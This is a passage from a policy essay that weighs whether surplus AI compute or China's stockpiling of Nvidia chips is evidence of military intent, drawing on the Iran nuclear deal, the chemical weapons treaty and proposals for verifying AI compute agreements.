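| Training run of 10²⁴ operations | 33,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 155,000 |
| DeepSeek V3, as disclosed | 116,000 | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 10,000 copies of a model for a year | 820,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 6,200 |
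| Training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 16.5 million | 1 in 62 | 1 in 310 |

### A bomb's worth of enrichment

Producing the weapons-grade uranium for one bomb takes about 4,800 SWU, a twentieth of what the Bushehr reactor needs in a year. That share is larger than any in the table, and 4,800 SWU is about a third of the gap between credible estimates of the reactor's need.

The uncertainty about China's total compute is much larger than the compute needed for any work that anyone would want to find. ChinaTalk assumes that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, and its estimate of the total ranges from 1.9 million to 5.6 million chips depending on that assumption. Lowering the rate from 20% to 19% adds about 147,000 chips to the estimate, more than the 100,000 needed for the frontier run.

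Enriching uranium for ten bombs takes ten times as much work as for one, or half of what the Bushehr reactor needs in a year. A state that has trained one model can copy it almost for free and needs more chips only to run the copies. The finished model uses no chips while idle, so a later count of the country's compute would not reveal it.

### What the American armed forces use

*Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck thousands of Iranian targets in the opening days of the war that began in February 2026, with the help of AI platforms from the American company Palantir. The amount of compute used is not public.

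Everyday office use is easier to estimate. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's digital and AI office runs data systems that reach about 3 million users and is adding AI models through a platform called GenAI.mil. If each of those users processed 100,000 tokens a day, a hundred times what ChinaTalk assumes for a casual user, together they would need about 15,600 chips, or 0.1% of the American total.

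The armed forces are nevertheless looking for much more compute. SpaceX was in talks to supply the Pentagon with billions of dollars' worth of AI data-centre capacity, but the deal could still fall through (Chen (2026), in *SpaceX reportedly eyes Pentagon AI infrastructure deal*). A $7 billion deal would equal about 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. The Army received 200 proposals when it asked industry for ideas, and Myers (2026), in *The Army wants to build a better data center*, reported in June that it was going ahead with data centres.

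In November the Army offered land at nine bases to companies that would build commercial data centres and their own power plants. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) lists Pine Bluff Arsenal among the sites. A foreign analyst could be as suspicious of a data centre there as Soviet visitors were of the derelict weapons-filling lines in 1991, even if all its customers were civilian.

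The Pentagon rents compute from companies, so its use would appear in their accounts as ordinary commercial demand and make the country's surplus look smaller.

### What the Chinese armed forces ask for

Most public evidence about China's military AI comes from the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) requests for bids from suppliers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the PLA's AI requests covered decision support, better sensors and ways to combine data from different sources. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, October 2025) reported that the PLA was adopting DeepSeek's models.

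CSET analysts McFaul and Bresnick have since described the requests in more detail in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, after analysing thousands of notices from three years. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight path analysis and comparing images. Another wanted one to control groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training system that could work with DeepSeek and similar models and carry out "intelligent attack".

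Where the notices give quantities, they are small. The 16 H100s were for a laboratory modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with AI models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Another notice was for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, or about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. There are many such requests, though. Tom's Hardware, citing The New York Times, reported that PLA units sought Nvidia chips in about 500 of 3,800 procurement records.

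These notices are poor evidence of how much compute the PLA uses. A notice shows what a unit wanted but may not show whether the unit got it, and the most sensitive projects are the least likely to appear in public. McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA does not need American chips and could not rely on them. Taipei Times (2025) reported another researcher's claim that the PLA was increasingly choosing Huawei's chips, which Reuters could not confirm. Changing suppliers would not make military work much easier to see in a national compute total.

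ChinaTalk estimates that government surveillance, military-adjacent work and industrial AI together use the equivalent of 45,000 H100s running continuously, about a fifth of the compute it estimates China uses to run models. The author calls this his least certain figure and says that military use "leaves essentially no public trace". Much of the work may take place in ordinary companies, and CSET found that research institutions without well-documented defence links were winning military AI contracts. An analyst who subtracted civilian use from China's total would therefore subtract some military use too.

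### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, a run that takes 100,000 chips for 165 days today would take 12,500 chips for the same time two years later. If China's compute doubled each year, the run's share of the national total would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. At the slow end of the range, the run would still need about 30,000 chips. The estimate comes from language benchmarks and may not hold for models that depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

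A state can avoid training its own model by waiting for an open one. Estimates published in 2024 and 2025 put the best open models between about three months and a little over a year behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. A military that can accept that delay needs compute only to adapt and run the model, as the PLA seems to be doing with DeepSeek. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have reportedly done this with American models.

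*Mind the Gap* (2024) criticised governments for regulating models by their training compute. It argued that compute thresholds were a poor guide to what a model can do, and in practice exempted the models that armed forces were already using for surveillance and targeting. It also observed that almost no model had passed the main American threshold. The largest training runs have since passed it, but a smaller model adapted by an armed force would still fall below it.

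Companies could stop releasing their best models, and the delay would then grow. They could not recall the models that people had already downloaded.

### Why a decisive lead might need frontier scale

An open model gives a state no lead over its rivals, because they can download it too. A government that wants a decisive advantage would have to train a better model than anyone else has, and keep doing so as others caught up.

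David Deptula, a retired American general quoted by Ma, says that a shortage of computing capacity "could be catastrophic", because armed forces will have to train AI on huge amounts of intelligence, targeting and logistics data. He points to the Iran war, Iran's attacks on Amazon data centres in the Middle East, and Ukraine's drones. But the drones are better evidence that military AI needs little computing capacity, since they use small models and cheap chips. Iran's attacks show that it thought the data centres were worth hitting, but it might have thought so even if they did little military work.

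A government may also not trust its suppliers. After a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's terms of use, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, said he was alarmed that a model might refuse a request during a war. A government with that worry might want its own frontier model, or it might settle for an open model or a contract with fewer restrictions.

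A military frontier run would be much easier to notice among China's training runs than in its total compute. ChinaTalk estimates that all training in China uses roughly 300 million chip-hours a year, while a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 400 million. If this rough estimate is even approximately right, China could not add such a run without greatly changing how it uses its best chips. In the United States, OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the same run would use only 6% of them while it lasted.

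Running many copies can also take a lot of compute. A million copies processing 50 tokens a second each would need about 225,000 chips, or 8% of China's stock and 1.6% of America's. At 500 tokens a second, they would need 2.25 million chips, or 80% of China's stock and 16% of America's. A government that wanted to have a million AI agents work on cyber operations or weapons research would therefore need capacity on a national scale.

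### What a surplus would then show

If small models and adapted open ones are enough for a state's military purposes, a state doing this work is about as likely to have surplus compute as one that isn't. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and a surplus is almost useless as an indicator. The lack of a surplus wouldn't be reassuring either, because almost any country with a few hundred advanced chips could do the work.

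A state that wants a decisive lead is more likely to build far more compute than it needs commercially. But companies competing to build the best commercial models do the same, so in a country with a large AI industry, a surplus would barely raise the probability of a military or prohibited programme. A surplus would be stronger evidence against a country with 100,000 connected chips, few AI companies and no foreign customers, since it would have far fewer innocent reasons to own them.

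A government could also avoid building a surplus by planning to take its companies' chips when it needed them. Moving 80% of China's chips to military work would leave companies unable to get compute and raise rental prices, so observers would see a sudden shortage instead of a surplus. Chinese companies already complain of shortages that have commercial causes, so a shortage would be ambiguous evidence too, unless it was sudden and affected many companies at once.

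## What does China's stockpiling of advanced chips show about its intent?

Chinese companies have repeatedly rushed to buy advanced AI chips before US restrictions took effect. This is weak evidence that China wants the chips for weapons, because any firm that expects to lose its supplier will stock up. In 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government limited companies' access to Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell. This is more revealing, because it is hard to reconcile with building a military reserve.

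### What Chinese buyers sought, and when

The United States began restricting sales of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for the Chinese market, and Washington later restricted those too, the A800 in October 2023 and the H20 in April 2025. In December 2024, Washington restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. The United States and its allies also tightened controls on chipmaking machines.

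The Financial Times, Reuters and The Information reported the large chip and memory purchases of 2023 to 2025, relying on unnamed sources. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, compiles the equipment figures.

| Date | What Chinese buyers sought | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| By August 2023 | A800s and other Nvidia chips | $5 billion ordered | Unnamed sources |
| 2023 | Chipmaking equipment | $36.6 billion | Trade association |
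| First half of 2024 | High-bandwidth memory from Samsung | About 30% of Samsung's revenue from it | One unnamed source |
| 2024 | Chipmaking equipment | $49.6 billion | Trade association |
| January to March 2025 | H20s | $16 billion ordered | Unnamed sources |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | H200s and AMD's equivalent | 3.4 million requested, 879,868 approved | US licence records |
| Late July to October 2026 | H200s and related Nvidia products | $2.4 billion sold | Nvidia |
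| November 2026 | H200s waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Two unnamed sources |

Nvidia's accounts support the H20 figure. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, said the new restriction had stopped it from shipping another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter. These add up to $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion. The memory figure is harder to use, because a share of Samsung's revenue does not show how many AI chips the buyers could equip.

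Purchases of chipmaking equipment in China rose by 35% in a year, but the total includes purchases by foreign-owned factories and machines for making ordinary chips. In April 2026 the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that China was still the largest market for such equipment despite the restrictions.

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H20. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule that followed in January capped shipments to China at half the number Nvidia sold for use in the United States, and required outside testing of the chips and checks on buyers.

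The approvals became public in November 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The entries read "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they are not evidence of deliveries. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

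CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong by November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy only 120,000 chips even at $20,000 each, about half the price implied by the unofficial Chinese market a year earlier. Either the estimate is too high or Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, in which case they would be a supplier's inventory rather than a Chinese stockpile.

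### Five explanations

Chinese firms may have been buying ahead of a ban, or competing with each other for scarce chips. The state may have wanted to make its technology industry independent of foreign suppliers. Or the armed forces may have wanted the chips, for current work or for a conflict that would cut off supply.

| Explanation | Who buys | When | How much | Where the chips go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
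| Buying ahead of a ban | Firms that already use such chips | Just before an expected restriction | Future years' needs | The firms' data centres and warehouses |
| Commercial rivalry | The largest AI companies | Whenever they can get chips | As many as their rivals, or more | Data centres serving customers, at home or abroad |
| State self-reliance | Chip factories and Chinese chip designers | Steadily, following official plans | Many tools and much memory, but few foreign processors | Factories, with limits on imported chips |
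| Current military use | Military units, defence universities and their agents | When a project needs them | Few | Military laboratories |
| Preparation for conflict | State bodies, or firms acting for them | Before a date only the government knows | A reserve beyond current use | Secure sites on the mainland |

The timing of the early purchases fits nearly every explanation. A company buying ahead of a ban, a company racing its rivals and a government preparing for war would all have wanted as many H20s as possible in early 2025.

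### Why a threatened embargo weakens the evidence

A surplus usually raises suspicion because a buyer with only civilian aims has little reason to pay for more than it needs. An embargo, or the threat of one, gives every buyer a reason to stockpile. If states without weapons aims are as likely to stockpile under that threat as states with them, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the stockpile is not evidence of intent.

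The size of a stockpile is not much help either. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A company whose needs grew that fast and that wanted to cover the next two years before a ban would have to buy

2.5 + 2.5² = 8.75

times as much as it needed this year, on top of this year's purchases. An inspector who compared its stock with its present use would find an enormous surplus at an ordinary internet company.

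Rationing also inflates orders, because buyers who expect the seller or a licensing office to cut their requests have a reason to ask for more than they need. The 3.4 million chips in the licence applications, of which about a quarter were approved, are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese firms needed.

An embargo can also explain secrecy, because a Chinese company that wants a restricted chip for a shopping app has to hide the purchase just as a missile laboratory does. Iraq had no such reason for secrecy when it bought 39 tonnes of growth media in the name of its hospitals, because it could buy hospital media openly.

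Stockpiles can still be dangerous under the embargo because a government could take its companies' chips in a war, whatever the companies' reasons for buying them. The US government can reasonably worry about that ability without treating the purchases as evidence of intent.

### What Beijing did when it could buy

China's response when the United States relaxed its controls is better evidence. In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. A government building a reserve for a conflict should have welcomed the chips, particularly as Washington could have reversed the decision. But that August Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work. Nvidia later said that it had sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to late October, compared with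 $4.6 billion in the quarter before the April restriction took full effect.

Officials said they did this because they feared that Nvidia's chips might contain hidden ways to track or disable them. That fear would make armed forces avoid American chips in particular. The stated fear could also have been a pretext for pushing customers towards Huawei.

Beijing treated the H200 in a similar way. Chinese officials approved the first deliveries case by case in August 2026, and most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). CNA relayed a report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training models, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. These limits fit a plan for self-reliance, in which China would import a small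 number of the chips that domestic firms can't match and reserve the rest of the market for those firms.

The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would have added about a fifth to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates China has. Beijing kept them out of the mainland while prices on the unofficial market roughly tripled in a year. This put a heavy burden on China's own AI companies, which I would not expect a government preparing for an imminent conflict to accept. But Hong Kong is Chinese territory, so Beijing could probably move the chips to the mainland quickly in an emergency, if they were still there.

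A country that could make its own chips would suffer less from sanctions in peacetime and could also fight a longer war. According to MERICS, a German research institute on China, Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for an "independent and controllable" AI industry, a shift it links to American restrictions. China's purchases of equipment and memory are consistent with both self-reliance and preparation for conflict, as is its reluctance to depend on Nvidia. The evidence counts much more against a rush to build a military reserve of American chips than against a long-term effort to withstand an embargo.

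### Where the smuggled and rented chips went

Smuggled chips might seem more likely to go to the military than chips companies buy openly. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that smuggled Nvidia chips provided 22% of China's AI compute and computers rented abroad another 24%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Reuters found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips.

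Many of the known Chinese users of advanced chips are commercial. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that data centres in South-East Asia received about $3 billion of servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and that their operators rented computing power to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. A company can't stockpile computing power it rents, because the supplier can switch it off.

In November 2026 the American government moved to require licences for large rentals of AI computing power to Chinese companies. Within weeks the AI company Moonshot had abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, and reports suggested that its rival Zhipu might have to delay its next model until 2027. Companies with large chip reserves would not have felt the change so quickly. This is weak evidence about whether a military reserve exists, because the armed forces would be unlikely to share one with these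 companies.

### Buyers with links to the military

The licence records seem to be more direct evidence of military buyers. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and together account for 31% of the approved chips.

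But these companies run some of China's largest messaging, shopping and search services, or make millions of cars, and would want AI chips even if they had no military contracts. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, noted that some of the approved buyers joined the list only after their licences had cleared. A company's presence on the list is a reason to ask where its chips go, but it doesn't show that they go to the military.

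Procurement notices are much stronger evidence that the military wants the chips. *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (Costello, 2026) uses more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records to trace a network of 374 companies. Military buyers used intermediaries, shell firms and rented computing services, and the paperwork often disguised American chips inside supposedly domestic servers. Newtalk (2026), a Taiwanese news site, reported that military-linked units sought Nvidia chips for cybersecurity, nuclear simulation and AI development between 2019 and 2025. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is under US sanctions, recently obtained H200s.

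The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* found that the requests were for far fewer chips than the 100,000 or more that, according to an Nvidia spokesman, advanced AI systems typically run on. Nvidia has an interest in that comparison, and much military AI work needs far fewer chips. The notices therefore show military use but not a stockpile.

### What the two governments say

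American officials agree that China's military wants advanced chips, but they have disagreed about what to do. Kessler defended the January 2026 rule by saying that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In November the same government tightened its rules on rented chips and on sales to South-East Asia.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) argued that China was trying to evade US export controls to obtain chips for "intelligentised warfare", the Chinese military's term for using AI in weapons, command and logistics, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). Nvidia said that its licences had come with strict conditions and that it had stopped shipping H200s to China. In December, ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI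 lead even with chip controls* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told Congress that the company had broken no trade laws.

China's government treats the controls as an attack on its development. After the November rule, its commerce ministry promised countermeasures to "firmly safeguard national sovereignty, security, and development interests", according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. The two Chinese agencies that Reuters asked about the chips in Hong Kong did not respond. Beijing could weaken suspicion about its intent by explaining who may import chips and for what, but that would also give Washington a list of targets for the next round of controls.

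### What would strengthen the inference

Idle chips would be more suspicious if their owners were short of computing power elsewhere. A company that stores new processors in a warehouse while renting others at triple the old price is probably holding them for somebody else. Idle data centres alone are weaker evidence, because Chinese local officials have built many for civilian reasons. The chips in Hong Kong were idle because a known import restriction was keeping them there.

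Buyers with no commercial use for the chips would also be a worse sign. Several have already turned up, but their purpose is still unclear. The US government approved H200 sales to New Matrix, a company whose listed office near Beijing is empty, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Corporate records tie its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. An Nvidia partner also agreed to lease 300 servers to what CBS News described as a small whisky importer in Taiwan. A front company is strong evidence that someone is hiding the real user, but that user might be a military laboratory or an AI company that can't buy the chips legally. To find out, investigators would have to trace the chips to the building where they run.

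The timing of purchases could be more informative than their size. If Washington credibly lifted its controls for several years and Chinese buyers still hoarded chips, fear of a ban would no longer explain it. A sudden reversal by Beijing would also be worrying, because it has spent two years telling companies to buy Chinese chips and would need a good reason to change course. For example, it might admit all the waiting chips at once and send them to state-run sites when no new American restriction was expected.

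## Can an agreement settle how much capacity counts as civilian?

An agreement can settle how much capacity a country may have, but negotiators have mostly done this without agreeing on how much the country needs for civilian use. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's enrichment capacity to about 4% of what it would need to fuel its only power reactor. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets fixed allowances only for chemicals that have almost no civilian use.

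If an agreement sets a limit, inspectors can count the machines and compare the total with it, so a critic no longer has to argue that a plant is larger than its owner needs and then explain why. A breach is also better evidence of weapons intent than a surplus alone, because an innocent state that benefits from the agreement has a reason to keep to it. If 40% of states with a weapons programme would openly break the limit, and only 5% of states without one would, the likelihood ratio is 8, as in the earlier example where innocent states rarely overbuild. But the other 60% of states with a programme would keep to the limit or hide their work, so counting declared machines would not expose them.

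### "Practical needs"

In November 2013 Iran signed an interim deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The *Joint Plan of Action* (2013) promised that a final agreement would allow enrichment within "mutually agreed parameters consistent with practical needs", but did not define those needs. Iran agreed to install no more centrifuges and to stop enriching above 5% for six months. It could keep half of its uranium enriched to 20% to make fuel for the Tehran research reactor, but had to dilute the rest.

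Each side then chose its own number. On 7 July 2014 Ayatollah Khamenei, who put Iran's eventual need at 190,000 SWU a year, said that the West wanted it to accept 10,000 (The Iran Primer, *Latest on Nuke Talks*, 2014). A week later an Iranian website calculated that the Bushehr reactor needed 190,738 SWU (summarised in The Iran Primer, *Iran's Practical Nuclear Needs*). Specialists at Princeton had estimated about 100,000, according to Inter Press Service. An unnamed Iranian official also claimed that each power plant needed at least 100,000 first-generation centrifuges. At 0.79 SWU each, 100,000 of them would supply 79,000 SWU, less than half the website's figure.

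The two sides also disagreed about whether to count Bushehr toward Iran's enrichment needs. The website accepted that Iran would not need the capacity until its Russian fuel contract ended in 2021. Kimball and Davenport, in *Iran's Claims About Its Practical Needs for Uranium Enrichment*, replied that a 1992 agreement required Russia to fuel the reactor for its entire life. Iran's advocates answered that foreign suppliers had failed the country before, and that a fuel cut-off could cost $4 billion a year if it built 20 reactors. This disagreement was about how far Iran should trust Russia, so better arithmetic could not have settled it.

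### The 2015 limits

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) repeated the phrase "practical needs" and set precise limits. The comparisons with civilian need below use the earlier estimates for Iran's reactors.

| Limit | Amount | Compared with civilian need | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 first-generation machines, about 4,000 SWU a year | 4% of Bushehr's need | 10 years |
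| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg as hexafluoride gas, about 200 kg of uranium | Under four days of fuel for Bushehr | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | Enough for Bushehr's fuel, too low for the Tehran reactor's | 15 years |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes, later 90 | Set at Iran's estimated need | 15 years |

The centrifuge limit makes more sense as a limit on weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Talks Alert, July 7* describes the aim as keeping capacity too low for Iran to make a bomb's worth of uranium before others could detect and stop it. At 4,000 SWU a year, making one weapon's worth from natural uranium takes 12 to 14 months. Starting with the permitted stock, which represents about 940 SWU of work, would shorten that to nine to 12 months. Kimball and Davenport had suggested keeping about half of Iran's 10,000 operating centrifuges, which is very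 close to the final figure.

The permitted capacity could still have helped fuel the planned research reactor at Arak. The deal required Iran to rebuild the unfinished reactor so that it would not produce weapons-grade plutonium. The new core would hold about 350 kg of uranium oxide enriched to at most 3.67% and last roughly 250 days. Replacing the whole core each time it was used up would take about 2,100 SWU a year, half of what Iran could still produce.

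The negotiators estimated civilian need where they could agree on the uses. The redesigned Arak reactor needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, so they added up the amounts for reactors, medical research and reserves. Iran had to offer anything beyond 130 tonnes for export. If no commercial supplier could be found for the Tehran reactor's 19.75% enriched uranium, the other governments would deliver it in batches of about 5 kg. They would send each new batch only after inspectors confirmed that Iran had made the last one into fuel or isotope targets.

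The 300 kg stock limit also excluded finished Russian fuel, so Iran could keep tonnes of enriched uranium at Bushehr without exceeding the limit. Fuel made in Iran would be exempt only if a technical group agreed that nobody could readily turn it back into gas for centrifuges. The important question was how quickly the uranium could become weapons material.

### Making room for growth

The deal's preface envisaged Iran moving gradually to "a commercial programme". Iran would submit a long-term enrichment plan to the IAEA, which would check each year that the work matched it. After eight years Iran could start making up to 200 centrifuges a year of each of two advanced types, without rotors for the first two years.

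The number of centrifuges stops being a reliable measure of capacity when the machines improve. Under a hypothetical ceiling of 10,200 separative work units (SWU) described by the Arms Control Association, a country could run 10,200 first-generation centrifuges or only 2,100 to 3,300 of a newer type. The 2015 deal avoided this problem for ten years by allowing only first-generation centrifuges for production. For years 11 to 13, it would use measured output instead. *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution to the IR-1, IR-2m and IR-4* (2016), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the method.

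The growth plan was secret until the Associated Press obtained it. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016) argued that it should have been public. The secrecy made the bargain harder to judge, because outsiders could read the limits for the first years but not how fast they would loosen. Kimball and Davenport had instead wanted a rule that let capacity rise only if Iran built reactors that no foreign supplier would fuel. Their rule would have tied growth to an event that inspectors could see.

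The limits immediately cut the number of installed centrifuges by about two thirds to 6,104, including machines left idle or set aside for other work at Fordow, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2015). They also reduced the uranium stock from 10,000 kg. The deal allowed up to 24 days to resolve a dispute over access to undeclared sites. Five of the eight members of its joint commission could decide such a dispute, so the United States, the EU and the three European governments could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

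Nothing in the deal prevented a party from leaving, and the United States left in 2018. Iran began exceeding the limits the next year. By then a breach was much weaker evidence of weapons intent, because Iran was no longer getting the sanctions relief it had been promised. The deal also included a statement that its provisions set no precedent for other countries, so its limits never became a general standard.

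The 3.67% limit has returned in recent talks. On 9 November 2026, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relayed an Al Arabiya report that Washington would accept enrichment at that level if Iran diluted its 60% uranium. Six days later, an Iranian spokesman denied that the two sides were discussing enrichment limits, according to Report.az's *Baghaei* (2026). The reported terms include no limit on centrifuges, but disposing of the 60% stock matters more while Iran still has it.

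### A tonne of nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not need to estimate each country's demand for nerve agents, because they have almost no use except as weapons. Its Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous chemicals, including sarin and VX. A member state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons. It may have one small production plant, with no reaction vessel larger than 100 litres. One other site may make up to 10 kg a year for protective work. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine don't have to declare that production.

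A tonne of chemical agents is more than enough for research but too little for a war. In 2002, American analysts thought Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes.

The convention has no such ceilings for chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Phosgene, a poison gas in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year has to declare it, and one that makes more than 200 tonnes is open to inspection. Chlorine, the subject of the CIA's argument about Iraq, is not on any of the convention's lists. Production can therefore grow with civilian demand, and governments still have to judge whether a very large plant is suspicious, as they did before the treaty.

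The Biological Weapons Convention has neither allowances nor declaration thresholds. A weight limit would do little because a small stock of an agent can be grown into a large one, and a limit on fermenters would have to allow for those used by the drug and food industries. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States planned to check each other's plants for excess capacity. The plan might have produced some working figures, but it led only to a few visits.

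### Caps and registers for AI

No government has accepted a limit on AI compute, but researchers have drafted several. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which four name a figure. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the two loosest would ban those above 10²⁷. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the lower limit in a month, and 100,000 would reach the higher one in 11 months. The limits differ so much because the researchers disagree about what is dangerous. None of them sets an allowance for a country's civilian use.

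The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would monitor training from 10²² operations, which 16 chips could complete in about three weeks. This would cover the Chinese military laboratory that asked for 16 H100s, if it trained on them for a month. The agreement would also ban training above a higher limit, which DeepSeek V3 exceeded by a factor of about 3.5.

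*The Closing Window* (2026) builds on that draft. It proposes that states move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that makes the cap easier to evade. Companies could keep running existing models, so most growth in civilian demand could continue without anyone having to estimate it. But inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one, and reinforcement learning has made that harder.

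A register of chips is the easiest part of an agreement to introduce. Owners would report how many chips they have and where, and update the entry after every sale. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could do this within a year. They also considered registering any data centre that uses more than a megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, because its owner could later install AI chips. That would add thousands or tens of thousands of sites. With a register, inspectors would have a figure for capacity and could notice missing chips, but they wouldn't know what the chips were being used for.

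Critics point out that the more ambitious proposals rely on technology that isn't ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded that treaty plans depend on chips that meter their own use and on cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and that neither works well enough yet for governments to rely on. A cap agreed today would therefore begin with registers, site visits and informants.

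### A billion dollars of weather simulation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, suggests a way to avoid setting a baseline. Owners would declare their large clusters (thousands of chips working for months) and what they used them for. Inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete and that the uses were within the rules. A country could own any amount of compute as long as it could account for it.

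One of the paper's examples is a company that claims to have spent $1 billion on weather simulation. At an assumed price of $2 per H100 hour, that is 500 million chip-hours. The largest known training runs of 2025 took about 400 million, so a false claim of this size could hide one of them. Under an accounting system, checking whether the chips ran weather code, for instance by repeating part of the work on a computer both sides trust, is better than arguing from surplus that nobody needs so much forecasting. If the chips did run weather code, the company has not trained a forbidden model, though it may have wasted its money. Inspectors can still use the implausible size of the claim to decide where to look first.

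Declarations are thus the starting point, and inspections are used for narrower tasks, such as confirming that chips have not gone to an undeclared site or that nobody has tampered with their security features. The paper describes six layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer should eventually be able to verify compliance alone. The technical layers could probably be evaded until much more research is done, while the human ones could start sooner.

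If inspectors had a 90% chance of noticing a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden data centre, a careful violator would build the data centre because it is less likely to be detected. The paper also deliberately leaves out small-scale use, partly to limit government intrusion. Most of the known military uses of AI are small, so they would not be covered.

### Checking without seeing the secrets

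Owners would resist declaring their work because it includes model weights (a trained model's internal numbers), data and code, the most valuable things an AI company has. Brazil put screens around its centrifuges for a similar reason. The 2015 Iran deal protected commercial secrets only by asking inspectors to take every precaution with them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes a technical solution called confidential computing. The company and the inspectors first agree on a test program. The company then supplies its encrypted model, and the inspectors supply their encrypted tests. The chip runs the program and releases only a short answer, such as pass or fail, so neither side sees the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But according to the paper, attackers could probably break into current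 versions, and a government would be reluctant to trust a rival's chips to keep its secrets.

A cluster's location is less sensitive than its contents. The paper notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. That comparison is less reassuring after Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in 2026, although the largest sites can already be found by satellite.

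### Who would set the number, and how often?

Governments might still want to agree on a national baseline for how much compute counts as civilian. Companies know the most about demand, but they would benefit from a high figure, and a rival government would want a low one.

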